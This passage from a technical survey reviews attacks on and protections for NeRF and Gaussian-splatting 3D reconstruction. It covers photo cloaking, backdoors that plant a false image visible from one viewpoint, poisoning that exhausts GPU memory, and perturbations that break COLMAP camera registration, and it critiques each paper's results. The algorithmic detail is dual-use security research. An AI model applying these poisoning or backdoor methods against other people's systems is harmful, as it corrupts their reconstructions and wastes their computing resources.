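| JPEG, quality 90 | 14.71 | 42.2 |
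| JPEG, quality 60 | 20.13 | 14.8 |
| Downsampling by 2 | 19.12 | 41.4 |
| Downsampling by 4 | 18.73 | 10.9 |

At JPEG quality 60, the cloak does about as much damage as random noise did in the main experiments at ε = 8 (20.34 dB and 10.2). Song and colleagues give no result for a compressed photograph without a cloak, so some of the remaining damage may come from the compression itself. Adding noise hardly raised the PSNR, but few people add noise to a picture before using it, whereas websites routinely compress and shrink uploads.

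### Protecting a finished NeRF

AegisRF faces a different difficulty, because the renderings have to stay good. Kim and colleagues leave the NeRF unchanged and train two small networks beside it. One proposes a change in colour and density at every point. The other gives each position a sensitivity $s$ between 0 and 1, which limits the density change $\delta_\sigma$:

$$\hat\delta_\sigma=B\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta_\sigma}{B}\Big),\qquad B=(1-s)\,\bar\sigma$$

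where $\bar\sigma$ is the scene's mean density. Suppose $\bar\sigma$ is 10 and the first network proposes a change of 5. At a position with $s=0.9$ the limit is 1 and the change shrinks to about 1, while at $s=0.2$ the limit is 8 and the change is 4.4. Plain clipping would also enforce the limit, but it would block the gradient whenever a proposal exceeded it, and it gave weaker protection in their tests.

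The sensitivity $s$ is learned without manual labels. The training loss rewards errors by the recognition software and penalises differences between the renderings and the real photographs, so $s$ rises wherever a change in density would be visible. After training, $s$ was high in empty space, where added density looks like fog, and low around complicated objects such as chairs.

In ten indoor scenes, an object detector's average precision fell from 44.35% to 0.20%, while image quality (PSNR) barely changed, from 23.98 dB to 23.97 dB. PSNR was 22.25 dB with random sensitivities and 20.82 dB with no limit. The detector found only 4% to 6% of the objects in all three cases, so the sensitivity preserves image quality but adds little to the disruption.

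The protection is weaker against models other than the one the perturbations were made against. Perturbations made against the classifier ViT-B left two other classifiers, Swin-B and Mixer-B, correct on 41% and 45% of the renderings. Perturbations made against a VGG-based object detector lowered the share of objects that a Swin-based version found only from 66.6% to 52.7%. JPEG compression, blur, cropping and resizing weakened the protection less. Blur, for example, raised ViT-B's accuracy by 7 percentage points. These operations also made the renderings worse.

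A separate network produces the perturbation, and the owner can switch that network off. This is convenient when the owner keeps the model on a server and sends out only renderings, but anyone who obtains the files can also switch the network off.

*AdLift* (2025) extends the idea to Gaussian splatting scenes, using perturbations that are consistent across views to protect the scenes from editing by text instruction. These scenes, too, are sensitive to changes in geometry. According to the survey *Intellectual Property Protection for 3D Gaussian Splatting Assets* (2026), even small shifts in an ellipsoid's position can noticeably harm the rendering.

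### After publication

An ordinary attacker succeeds if one victim's reconstruction fails. An owner needs every reconstruction to fail, including those by people who choose their methods later. If $g$ is whatever someone does to the photographs first and $R$ the software they then use, the owner's real problem is

$$\max_\delta\ \min_{g,\,R}\ L\big(R(g(I+\delta))\big)$$

where $L$ is the damage to the reconstruction. The owner chooses $\delta$ once, without knowing $g$ or $R$. Most of the experiments above leave the photographs as they are and try one or a few models, so they measure the damage for a few favourable choices and not the minimum. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) puts it as having "only one chance to protect the images".

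Research on protecting single pictures from AI editing has tested this further, with discouraging results. According to *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026), JPEG compression and resizing substantially weaken the protection of portraits, particularly when applied one after the other. The same paper describes a cleaning method that needs no training and runs about 13.5 times faster than DiffPure, an earlier method that removes perturbations with a diffusion model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models*, general-purpose models used as denoisers outperform attacks designed for a specific protection scheme. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that standard preprocessing can remove a perturbation unintentionally.

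These results probably also apply to faint colour patterns such as Song and colleagues' cloak, which JPEG already weakens. They may apply less well to bent photographs, because compression does not move a displaced edge back into place. Someone trying to reconstruct the scene would have to estimate and reverse the deformation, or use a reconstruction method that tolerates it. Wu and colleagues tested neither compression nor purification, so this possible advantage is unproven.

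An owner also has no control over other people's photographs of the same place. Wu and colleagues warped every training photograph, but *PatchPoison* was tested with only some of them marked. In those tests, on synthetic objects and apparently with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, marking half of the photographs was enough to ruin the reconstruction (15.16 dB). With a quarter marked, the mean was 22.47 dB, and results varied widely between scenes. With a tenth marked, it was 29.68 dB, about 3 dB below the clean result. The protection may therefore have little effect if someone can find nine unmarked photographs for each marked one.

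## Planting an image visible from one viewpoint

Owners who perturb their photographs want the reconstruction to fail. The attacker behind IPA-NeRF, who replaced a road sign, needs it to look right from everywhere except one chosen position. Security researchers call this kind of attack a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, which here is the camera position $v'$. With $B$ for the false image, $I(F,v)$ for the view that a NeRF $F$ renders from $v$, and $I_v$ for the clean photograph, the attacker wants

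$$\min_F\ \|I(F,v')-B\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\neq v'}\|I(F,v)-I_v\|_2^2\le\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a small tolerance. Horváth and Józsa had a similar aim with IBRNet, but IPA-NeRF targets per-scene NeRFs, so the false image has to get into the weights.

### Rewriting the photographs during training

Jiang and colleagues divide the 200,000 training steps of the original NeRF design into 1,000 rounds. Each round of IPA-NeRF has four parts:

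1. Copy the half-trained NeRF and train the copy for ten steps towards the false image at $v'$.
2. Render the training viewpoints from the copy, in 100 batches of rays.
3. Clip every value to within ε = 32 levels of the clean photograph.
4. Train the original NeRF on these images for 200 steps.

Each round after the first starts from a NeRF that has already learned part of the change. Small changes can therefore add up across a thousand rounds, even though no training image ever differs from its original by more than 32 levels.

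The victim's NeRF never trains on the false image, and Jiang and colleagues leave out the photograph from $v'$, so the NeRF has to learn the illusion from the other views. This probably works because the copy and the original start each round with identical weights and are only ten steps apart. Training the original to match the copy's renderings then moves its weights towards the copy's, including the changes that produce the false image.

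### The viewpoints next to the planted one

A NeRF is a continuous function of position and direction, so a false image at $v'$ spills into the views around it. Jiang and colleagues limit this by adding a second term to the copy's loss:

$$\|I(F',v')-B\|_2^2+\eta\sum_{v\in N(v')}\|I(F',v)-\hat I_v\|_2^2$$

Here $F'$ is the copy, and η is 1 or 0 to switch the term on or off. The set $N(v')$ contains eight viewpoints for each chosen angle, at the corners and edge midpoints of a small curved rectangle around $v'$. No photographs exist from these positions, so the reference images $\hat I_v$ come from a NeRF trained on clean photographs. The default angles are 13° and 15°, giving 16 extra views.

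On the Lego bulldozer, with a picture of the Earth as the false image, the constraint raised PSNR on test views from 26.29 dB to 28.08 dB but lowered it at the planted view from 25.88 dB to 25.24 dB. Constraining every odd angle from 3° to 15° gave lower PSNR than this constraint did, with 26.88 dB on test views and 24.59 dB at the planted view. The view from 3° away is nearly the same as the view from $v'$, so keeping it correct conflicts directly with the false image.

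Constraining a single angle made the renderings most accurate at that angle, and accuracy fell most sharply towards $v'$. The default constraint therefore leaves a gap of 13° on each side of $v'$ where views are not constrained to match the real scene. Someone moving the camera past $v'$ would probably see the false image gradually appear and then fade.

### Quality at the planted view and elsewhere

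The main tests use the eight synthetic objects from the original NeRF paper and two false images chosen to be difficult, the Earth and a picture labelled "Starry". PSNR, in dB, measures closeness to the false image at the planted view and to the real scene in the other columns. For the neighbouring views, the comparison is with a clean NeRF's rendering of the real scene.

| Object and false image | Planted view | Training views | Test views | Neighbours at 13° and 15° |
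|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, Earth | 25.95 | 35.19 | 29.14 | 23.60 |
| Mean of eight, Earth | 25.08 | 32.26 | 26.89 | 22.37 |
| Mean of eight, "Starry" | 19.27 | 31.52 | 26.10 | 19.41 |
| Mean of eight, no attack | – | 30.89 | 29.79 | – |

The planted Earth has a typical error of about 14 levels and is still easy to recognise. "Starry" has an error of 28 levels and an SSIM of only 0.52, and much of its detail is missing. The chair is one of the better cases. Averaged over all eight objects, the attack with the Earth lowered PSNR on test views by 2.9 dB, which nearly doubles the squared error.

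The attacked NeRFs scored higher on the training views than the clean ones, even though their training images contained errors of up to 32 levels. The gap between training-view and test-view scores grew from 1.1 dB to 5.4 dB. This looks like overfitting, but Jiang and colleagues do not discuss it, and some of the gap could come from a difference in setup.

A larger perturbation budget did not consistently improve IPA-NeRF's results. On the bulldozer, with ε = 8, 16 and 32, the planted Earth scored 23.95, 25.31 and 25.24 dB, and the test views scored 26.56, 29.65 and 28.08 dB. A budget of 16 beat the default of 32 on both measures. The smallest budget damaged the other views most, although a smaller change to the photographs should damage them less. These results cover only one object and one false image, and chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, the illusion is clearly present at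 ε = 8, where NeRFail barely worked. IPA-NeRF can adapt its perturbation to the victim's current weights a thousand times, while NeRFail must use one pattern fixed before the victim starts training.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked Instant-NGP and Nerfacto, another fast NeRF, over 30,000 steps and 150 rounds. They planted a hot dog, a car, people and a signpost in scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a set of real indoor and outdoor places, without the constraint on neighbouring views. They attacked the original NeRF on four scanned household objects, each with 34 training images, and made a box show a gun. For the road scene they used Instant-NGP. The altered sign in that scene is a stop sign in the paper's introduction, but a "no passing" sign changed to "no parking" in its results section. For all these cases, the paper provides only selected pictures and no scores.

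### Altered photographs or an altered training run

IPA-NeRF changes only the training images, but it does so throughout training, and each change requires a copy of the victim's current weights. Someone who only uploads tampered photographs to a shared collection has no such access. To test whether photographs alone can plant the image, a researcher would have to save the final set, train a new NeRF on it from random weights, and look at the view from $v'$. Jiang and Zhang's team ran this kind of test for NeRFail, but their conference paper on IPA-NeRF doesn't report one, and the algorithm in it returns a trained model, not a set of photographs.

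The result of such a test is hard to predict. If the final photographs contain faint traces consistent with the same false structure, a new NeRF will probably reproduce it. But if the illusion depends on the copy and the original starting from the same weights, a new NeRF may average out the changes, as happened to the 2D perturbations in the NeRFail experiments.

Until tests show otherwise, IPA-NeRF is best treated as an attack by someone who controls the training run. The victim may never see the training images, so the attacker has little need to hide the perturbation. Clipping the perturbation to a budget therefore mainly serves to keep the other views close to the real scene.

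### Why the image disappears from a splatting model

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted IPA-NeRF to 3D Gaussian splatting in *StealthAttack* and found that the planted object hardly appeared. On Mip-NeRF 360, the adapted attack scored 13.23 dB on the pixels the object should cover, compared with 13.21 dB for a splatting model without any attack. They also tried pasting the object into the photograph from $v'$ and fitting the scene as usual, which scored 13.22 dB.

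Their explanation is that fitting removes the object as if it were noise, because it is inconsistent with all the other photographs. Cloning and splitting ellipsoids also helps remove it.

The way ellipsoids store colour probably contributes. In Kerbl and colleagues' design, each colour channel of an ellipsoid is a sum of 16 smooth functions of the viewing direction $d$, called spherical harmonics:

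$$c(d)=\sum_{l=0}^{3}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}k_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(d)$$

Fitting adjusts the coefficients $k_{lm}$. With so few functions, colour can't change abruptly with direction. Even if an attacker sets the coefficients to concentrate a change around one direction, the change is typically still at half strength about 30° away. A dog painted on a wall for one camera would therefore also change the wall's colour for every camera within tens of degrees, and fitting to the photographs from those cameras would shift the colour back towards the original.

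Fitting adds ellipsoids only by cloning or splitting existing ones, so few are likely to form in the empty air in front of the camera, where they could show the dog without changing the wall. A false surface can develop there more easily in a NeRF, because its network assigns a density to every point in space.

### Points that line up for one camera

StealthAttack puts the missing points in place before fitting begins. The attacker wants positions that are visible from $v'$ but not from other cameras, either because those cameras don't cover the area or because something blocks their view. To search for such positions, Ke and colleagues look for empty space. They divide a box around the scene into a grid $S$ and add up the opacities of the ellipsoids in each cell $s$ to get its density $\rho(s)$. Kernel density estimation then smooths these values into a density for any point $x$:

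$$f(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}K_h\big(x-c(s)\big)\,\rho(s),\qquad K_h(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{3/2}}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the centre of the cell, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how far the cell's influence reaches. Ignoring constant factors, with $h=1$ and a single occupied cell of density 10, a point one unit from the cell gets $10e^{-0.5}\approx6.1$ and a point three units away gets $10e^{-4.5}\approx0.11$, so the farther point is the better hiding place.

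For each pixel of the false object, the attacker searches along the ray from the camera at $v'$, starting 0.3 units in front of the camera and ending at the depth of the real scene. The attacker then places an ellipsoid of the pixel's colour where $f$ is lowest. Each pixel gets its own depth, so the object can be a set of scattered ellipsoids that look like a dog only from $v'$.

A low-density position is not always hidden from other cameras, since the middle of a room is empty and in full view of all of them. Varying the bandwidth from 0.1 to 10 changed the planted object's PSNR by at most 0.15 dB, so the results depend little on the details of the search. Ke and colleagues do not compare their positions with random ones along the same rays, a comparison that would show how much the density estimate contributes.

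The second part of the attack weakens the agreement between views. The photograph from $v'$ stays free of noise, while every other training photograph receives random noise whose strength falls during training:

$$I_k'=\mathrm{clip}(I_k+n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2),\qquad \sigma_t=\sigma_0\Big(1-\frac tT\Big)$$

With the preferred $\sigma_0=100$, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 100 at the start of training to 50 halfway through and zero at the end. Each photograph receives different noise, so early in training the photographs are much less consistent with one another and do less to remove the object. The rest of the scene sharpens later, as the noise fades.

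Ke and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the object scored above 25 dB and the test views lost no more than 3 dB.

| What the attacker changes | Planted object (dB) | Test views (dB) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from $v'$ | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and noise | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0 of 7 |
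| Photograph and points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 6 of 7 |
| Photograph, points and noise | 27.04 | 27.76 | 7 of 7 |

The added points account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Adding noise makes the attack succeed in one more scene and improves the planted view by 1 dB, but it degrades the other views by 1.6 dB. Noise also reduces the average number of ellipsoids in the model from 2.6 million to about 310,000, according to the supplement to *StealthAttack*. The supplement describes this as a saving in memory, but the reduction probably also explains part of the lost detail.

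Altering the photograph alone failed in every scene, so the attacker also has to supply the starting points. This is plausible if the victim downloads photographs packaged with camera positions and 3D points, but a victim who runs COLMAP on the photographs would replace the attacker's points with newly computed ones. The fading noise requires more access, since it has to change at every training step. Ke and colleagues therefore describe the points as classical data poisoning and the noise as a backdoor that needs a small change to the training.

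### Comparison with IPA-NeRF, and several planted views

Ke and colleagues compared the attacks on two more sets of real scenes, Tanks & Temples and Free, which has irregular camera paths. Each cell gives the PSNR in dB, first for the planted object and then for the test views.

| Attack | Mip-NeRF 360 | Tanks & Temples | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (splatting) | 13.21 / 29.45 | 13.15 / 30.60 | 12.00 / 26.80 |
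| IPA-NeRF on Nerfacto | 16.00 / 21.94 | 13.51 / 23.88 | 13.93 / 20.28 |
| IPA-NeRF on Instant-NGP | 17.60 / 20.00 | 16.05 / 20.29 | 18.94 / 20.43 |
| IPA-NeRF adapted to splatting | 13.23 / 27.39 | 13.43 / 28.53 | 12.60 / 24.71 |
| StealthAttack | 27.04 / 27.76 | 21.33 / 27.58 | 26.66 / 25.25 |

IPA-NeRF's scores on Nerfacto and Instant-NGP are much less impressive than the pictures Jiang and colleagues selected. Ke and colleagues trained these models for half as long (15,000 steps and 75 rounds) and turned on the constraint that Jiang and colleagues had left off for such scenes. Both choices may have weakened the attack, but they don't easily explain StealthAttack's lead of about 9 dB on Mip-NeRF 360.

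StealthAttack does worse where many cameras overlap, as would be expected of an attack that relies on places hidden from other cameras. On Free, the planted object scored 29.94 dB at the viewpoint with the least coverage, 26.66 dB at a typical one and 17.53 dB at the one with the most, where IPA-NeRF on Instant-NGP scored slightly higher, at 17.95 dB. On Tanks & Temples, StealthAttack averaged 21.33 dB, below the 25 dB threshold for success.

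The supplement counts successes over 36 cases from all three sets, but with looser limits. StealthAttack succeeded in 23 of them when test views could lose up to 8 dB, which means their squared error could grow more than sixfold. The seven successes out of seven on Mip-NeRF 360 therefore probably overstate how often the attack works, though the supplement gives no count for the original limit of 3 dB.

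An attacker can plant several images with almost no loss of quality. On Mip-NeRF 360, the planted views averaged 27.49 dB with two images, 27.04 dB with three and 26.95 dB with four, while test views stayed between 27.59 and 27.77 dB. The cameras were at least 90° apart, so the specks that form an object in one camera's view don't line up in the others. Cameras close together would be a harder test. In the one scene where Ke and colleagues varied the angle gradually, StealthAttack mainly affected views within 5° of the planted one, while IPA-NeRF damaged most views up to 20° away.

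### Handing over a finished model

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GaussTrap*, drop the pretence that the victim does the training. Their attacker fits the splatting scene, plants the image and uploads the finished model for others to download. The training repeats a cycle 2,500 times:

1. 25 steps on the false image at $v'$.
2. 5 steps on neighbouring views, rendered from a clean model.
3. 5 or 25 steps on the ordinary photographs (versions of the paper differ).

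In normal fitting with 100 photographs, each photograph gets about 1% of the steps. Here the planted view gets at least 45%, so the other photographs no longer override it. The fit can also keep cloning and splitting ellipsoids for up to 100,000 steps, which provides more ellipsoids to form the false image. Training without the neighbouring views left large black clouds near $v'$, and adding those views raised the PSNR of test views from 26.05 dB to 27.98 dB.

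The table compares GaussTrap with Hong and colleagues' adaptation of IPA-NeRF to splatting. Each cell gives the value in dB for the planted view, then for the test views.

| Scenes and planted image | Adapted IPA-NeRF | GaussTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects, Earth | 14.08 / 24.30 | 40.85 / 27.98 |
| Synthetic objects, "Starry" | 5.34 / 24.83 | 36.23 / 27.80 |
| Mip-NeRF 360, misleading object | 19.44 / 24.73 | 37.74 / 25.96 |
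| Tanks & Temples | 26.64 / 20.94 | 39.81 / 22.87 |

At 40.85 dB the typical error is a little over 2 levels, so the planted Earth is nearly perfect. The 26.64 dB for IPA-NeRF on Tanks & Temples may not be even a partial success, because Hong and colleagues appear to score the whole picture. If an object covers 5% of the picture and the model renders everything else correctly, a score of 13.4 dB on the object becomes 26.4 dB on the picture. Scoring only the object, as Ke and colleagues do, is therefore better.

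The claim that GaussTrap preserves the other views is weaker, because Hong and colleagues report no scores for a clean model alongside their own. In the *PatchPoison* experiments, splatting reached 32.96 dB on clean photographs of synthetic objects. This suggests that GaussTrap loses around 5 dB on such objects, though the two setups may differ.

Hong and colleagues also ran StealthAttack on Tanks & Temples, where it scored 24.46 dB at the planted view and only 9.64 dB at the neighbouring views. They report that it took 34 times as long as ordinary fitting, but Ke and colleagues measured 22 minutes for StealthAttack and 15 for ordinary fitting, about one and a half times as long. The discrepancy is so large that the two groups probably ran different procedures, so this comparison is not good evidence that GaussTrap is the better attack. GaussTrap also has an easier task, because its attacker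 controls everything about the fit.

The victim's camera does not have to match $v'$ exactly, because the disturbance covers a region several degrees wide. On Mip-NeRF 360, Hong and colleagues compared the poisoned model with a clean one at small angles from the planted view. The match was 17.81 dB at 1°, 19.15 dB at 2°, 20.73 dB at 3° and 22.36 dB at 4°. It rose to 27.86 dB at 5°, the angle of the neighbouring views used in training. The width of the region makes the attack easier to notice but also more practical, because a user or robot will rarely stop at the exact position the attacker chose.

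Hong and colleagues planted up to five images in one scene with slight losses. They found that removing a real object from a poisoned scene caused severe artefacts in views that had looked normal, which suggests that the false image shares ellipsoids with the real scene. Someone editing the model could therefore damage it without ever viewing the scene from $v'$.

### Editing colours that depend on the viewing angle

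An attacker can skip the fitting and edit a finished splatting file. In *ComplicitSplat* and *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull and colleagues do this by changing the coefficients $k_{lm}$, which control the direction-dependent colours. The attacker can give a car its ordinary paint from one side and a misleading texture from another. The altered file renders in standard software because the format already lets colour vary with direction to represent reflections.

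Spherical harmonics vary smoothly with viewing angle, which limits how narrow the effect can be. An edit that changes only their coefficients works better for a broad range of angles, such as all views from above, than for a single camera position. To confine an image to a few degrees, the attacker would also have to add or move ellipsoids, as StealthAttack and GaussTrap do.

The edit doesn't have to survive training, as with AdvIRL, but it reaches only people who download that file. The same is true of GaussTrap. Tampered photographs in a shared collection could reach everyone who builds a model from it, although an altered photograph alone planted nothing in Ke and colleagues' splatting tests.

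## Attacks on Gaussian splatting and feed-forward reconstruction

Altered photographs can also make a splatting model take far more memory and time to fit. In *Poison-splat*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) perturbed photographs so that fitting creates millions of unnecessary ellipsoids. In extreme cases the program runs out of memory and stops. The likely victim is a company that fits scenes from its customers' uploads and pays for the graphics cards.

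### Rough photographs and extra ellipsoids

Poison-splat is another bi-level problem, with the cost of fitting as the outer objective. Memory and time have no useful gradient with respect to the photographs, and neither does the number of ellipsoids. Lu and colleagues therefore maximise something simpler, the total variation of the images, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

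$$S_{\mathrm{TV}}(I)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{|I_{i+1,j}-I_{i,j}|^2+|I_{i,j+1}-I_{i,j}|^2}$$

A row of four pixels, all at level 100, has a total variation of zero. If an attacker with ε = 16 changes the levels to 116, 84, 116 and 84, each neighbouring pair differs by 32 and the total variation is 96.

Speckled images increase memory use and fitting time because they trigger the rule for adding ellipsoids. One large ellipsoid can represent a smooth wall. If the wall is speckled, that ellipsoid has the wrong colour at most of its pixels, and the errors produce large gradients for its position. The program therefore keeps cloning and splitting ellipsoids until they are small enough to reproduce the speckles. Lu and colleagues found that images with more total variation lead to more ellipsoids, which use more memory and take longer to fit.

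The speckles also have to agree between photographs, or fitting averages them away. To make them agree, the attacker uses a proxy, a splatting model fitted to the clean photographs:

1. Render the proxy from one of the camera positions.
2. Raise the total variation of the rendering with repeated sign steps. In the bounded version, clip the result to within ε of the clean photograph.
3. Train the proxy towards the roughened image, and go on to another camera.

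All the renderings come from the same ellipsoids, so roughness added in one camera's view appears on the same surface in the other views. When Lu and colleagues roughened each photograph separately, without a proxy, they got fewer ellipsoids than with one. The inconsistent noise in *StealthAttack* even lowered the count below that of an ordinary fit.

The table gives results for four scenes. "Hotdog" is a synthetic object and the others are real places from Mip-NeRF 360. Each cell lists the values for clean photographs, the attack at ε = 16, and the attack without a budget, in that order.

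| Scene | Ellipsoids (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Fitting time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotdog | 0.19 → 1.15 → 4.27 | 3.3 → 29.7 → 47.9 | 9 → 17 → 39 |
| Room | 1.51 → 7.13 → 16.0 | 12.3 → 46.2 → 57.5 | 25 → 48 → 76 |
| Counter | 1.20 → 4.63 → 11.2 | 10.8 → 29.8 → 80.7 | 26 → 38 → 62 |
| Bicycle | 5.79 → 10.1 → 25.3 | 17.7 → 27.1 → 63.2 | 33 → 44 → 81 |

At ε = 16, the number of ellipsoids grew about sixfold for "hotdog" but less than twofold for "bicycle". This fits the explanation, since the bicycle stands in grass, which is already rough, while the hot dog and its plate are smooth. With no limit on the perturbation, "counter" used 80.7 GB of GPU memory, nearly the full capacity of a large data-centre card. The photographs altered without a limit are visibly noisy, but this matters little if the service processes uploads automatically.

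Memory use depends on more than the number of ellipsoids. Training stores 59 parameters per ellipsoid, each with its gradient and two running averages, which takes about 1 GB per million ellipsoids. But the first million extra ellipsoids for "hotdog" added 26 GB. The renderer divides the image into tiles and lists each ellipsoid once for every tile it touches, so these lists probably account for much of the rest.

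Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on Mip-NeRF 360 in *DefenseSplat* and measured averages of 5.9 million ellipsoids, 21 GB and 61 minutes. Ke and colleagues' splatting models of seven scenes from the same dataset averaged 2.6 million ellipsoids, so the attack seems to have roughly doubled the count, although the two setups may differ.

### What the victim computes for itself

Lu and colleagues kept the camera positions computed from the clean photographs. A customer who uploads camera positions with the photographs could do the same. A service that estimates the positions itself would run COLMAP on the roughened photographs, which could produce different positions, fewer starting points or no usable result. A failed reconstruction would cost the service little, so the attack might fail at high budgets because the perturbation is too strong. The risk of this is harder to judge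 at ε = 16. In the *DefenseSplat* experiments, matching between views suffered mainly in the fine detail of the attacked photographs and much less in the coarse structure, so COLMAP may still find enough matches.

The attacker needs the photographs, their camera positions and enough computing power to fit a proxy, but no access to the victim's machine. Lu and colleagues call the attack white-box when the victim uses the same fitting procedure as the proxy. In their black-box test, the victim ran Scaffold-GS, a variant in which small networks predict ellipsoids around a set of anchor points. Photographs made with the ordinary proxy also increased the computing resources Scaffold-GS used. *RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also defends against Poison-splat, and its supplement repeats the black-box test on Scaffold-GS.

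### Breaking the estimate of camera positions

The step that Lu and colleagues left out is the target of *PoInit-of-View*, by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026). Programs such as COLMAP perform structure from motion, which recovers camera positions and a sparse set of 3D points from the photographs alone. To match distinctive points between photographs, the program describes the surroundings of each with a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and pairs points whose descriptors are similar. For a correct pair $x$ and $x'$ in two photographs, geometry requires

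$$x'^{\top}F\,x=0$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the two cameras. In effect, the partner of $x$ must lie on a particular line in the other photograph. The program discards pairs that violate this rule and adjusts all cameras and 3D points together until the points project close to where they appear in the photographs. A photograph with too few surviving matches is not registered, meaning that it gets no camera position and drops out of the reconstruction.

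The common descriptor, SIFT, summarises the directions and strengths of edges around a point in 128 numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore perturb the edges. With $G$ for an edge map, $R_i$ for a clean reference view and $A_j$ for a view that the attacker alters, they increase

$$L_{\mathrm{CVI}}=\|G(R_i)-G(A_j)\|_1$$

at the places where the same surface points appear. If the edges around a table's corner no longer look alike in two photographs, the descriptors differ and the program misses the match. Two further terms in the objective penalise a loss of SSIM and a rise in total variation, which keep the altered photographs similar to the originals and smooth. (Total variation is exactly what Poison-splat tries to increase.)

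COLMAP makes many yes-or-no decisions, so it provides no gradient. Wang and colleagues instead fitted a splatting model as a proxy and computed gradients through it. They altered 60% of the photographs, with ε = 16 and steps of 2 levels, and refreshed the proxy every ten iterations to keep up with the changes.

The next table shows the share of photographs that COLMAP registered.

| Scenes | Clean | Random noise | PoInit-of-View |
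|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects | 98.7% | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 96.2% | 94.8% | 26.9% |
| Tanks & Temples | 93.5% | 91.2% | 24.3% |

On Tanks & Temples, 40% of the photographs were untouched, but COLMAP registered only 24.3% of the total. Even if every registered photograph was clean, about two-fifths of the clean photographs must have failed to register. Many of them probably had good matches only with altered neighbours. An attacker who contributes some of the pictures in a collection can therefore cause other people's pictures to be dropped, although 60% is a large share to control. The effect was limited at small perturbation budgets and rose sharply above ε = 12.

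*PatchPoison*, which puts a checkerboard in the corner of the photographs, attacks the same stage by adding false matches that are easy to find, whereas PoInit-of-View removes true ones. A victim can notice this from the number of registered photographs, which fell from 298 to 7 in the scene "Auditorium". The average distance between projected and observed points, a common check of reconstruction quality, appeared to improve in that scene because it covers only the few photographs that still fit together.

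### Why the damage reaches several systems

Most programs for NeRF and Gaussian splatting start from COLMAP's output. If the camera positions are wrong or missing, the choice of 3D representation makes little difference. Wang and colleagues tested three systems on Tanks & Temples:

| System | PSNR (dB), clean → attacked | SSIM, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| COLMAP's own dense reconstruction | 11.92 → 8.96 | 0.436 → 0.372 |
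| Instant-NGP | 21.62 → 16.24 | 0.712 → 0.605 |
| Mip-Splatting | 23.93 → 17.63 | 0.833 → 0.684 |

None of these systems shares weights with the proxy, and the attacker doesn't need to know which representation the victim will use. The results for Instant-NGP and Mip-Splatting are good evidence that damage at the shared stage carries over, but weaker evidence of three separate vulnerabilities, because the same structure-from-motion program supplied the camera positions each time. Wang and colleagues leave other such programs to future work. The result for the dense reconstruction adds little, because even its renderings from unperturbed photographs score worse than a flat picture of average colour often would.

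The size of the loss in image quality is uncertain. Wang and colleagues took the clean scores from a public collection of results, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap between clean and attacked scores. They also do not explain how they scored test views whose cameras COLMAP had failed to register. On "Auditorium", Mip-Splatting still scored 18.86 dB after the attack, which is surprisingly high for a large hall if the model was fitted to only seven photographs. The claimed 25% advantage over earlier methods comes from a comparison with a single-view attack in the style of NeRFool, which did slightly less harm than random noise in these tests. NeRFool was designed for models that read the photographs directly, so it is a weak baseline.

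Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. If $m$ connections between photographs are critical, each photograph has at least $N$ distinctive points and $p$ is the probability that a point still finds its match, they bound the chance of failure by

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\ \ge\ 1-m\,e^{-\frac12\epsilon_c^2Np}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is a constant. A stronger attack makes $p$ smaller. The exponential then approaches 1 and the bound approaches $1-m$, which is zero or negative, so the guarantee disappears just when the attack should be most effective. The measured registration rates are a better reason to believe in the attack. One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons supports the explanation as well: a version that changed only pixel colours, without the edge term, left 91.2% of the photographs registered.

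The claim that the changes are imperceptible also has a problem. Over five scenes, the altered photographs had a PSNR of 27.8 dB against the originals, which is possible at ε = 16. But Wang and colleagues report 22.3 dB for the whole of Tanks & Temples. The lowest PSNR possible at ε = 16 is 24.0 dB, when every value changes by the full 16 levels, so either the 22.3 dB figure is wrong or the photographs exceeded the budget.

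### Feed-forward splatting models

A user can avoid both fitting and COLMAP by running a feed-forward model. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao and colleagues attacked three such models, giving each two photographs as input. DepthSplat needs the camera positions, while NoPoSplat and AnySplat do not. These models typically predict one ellipsoid for each input pixel, so two photographs of 256 by 256 pixels give 131,072 ellipsoids, however rough the pictures are. AnySplat merges nearby ellipsoids, so its count can vary below that limit. An attack that increases computation by adding ellipsoids can therefore do little to these models. Ordinary PGD works again, because the gradient no longer has to pass through a fitting process.

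The attacker increases the difference between each photograph and the model's rendering from the same position, measured by squared error plus 0.05 times LPIPS. This needs no target view or pseudo ground truth. With 50 steps and ε = 8, the attack lowered the mean PSNR on new views in RE10K and DL3DV, which are collections of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Model | RE10K (dB), clean → attacked | DL3DV (dB), clean → attacked |
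|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 21.09 → 6.82 | 22.21 → 6.54 |
| NoPoSplat | 22.50 → 8.82 | 21.91 → 11.44 |
| AnySplat | 18.94 → 10.20 | 19.34 → 14.43 |

At 6.82 dB, the typical error is 116 levels out of 255, about twice the error that NeRFool caused on IBRNet with the same budget. Unlike the single-view version of NeRFool, this attack also damages views the attacker did not optimise for. This is probably because a feed-forward splatting model renders every view from one set of ellipsoids, while IBRNet computes each view afresh and can still use undamaged combinations of source pixels.

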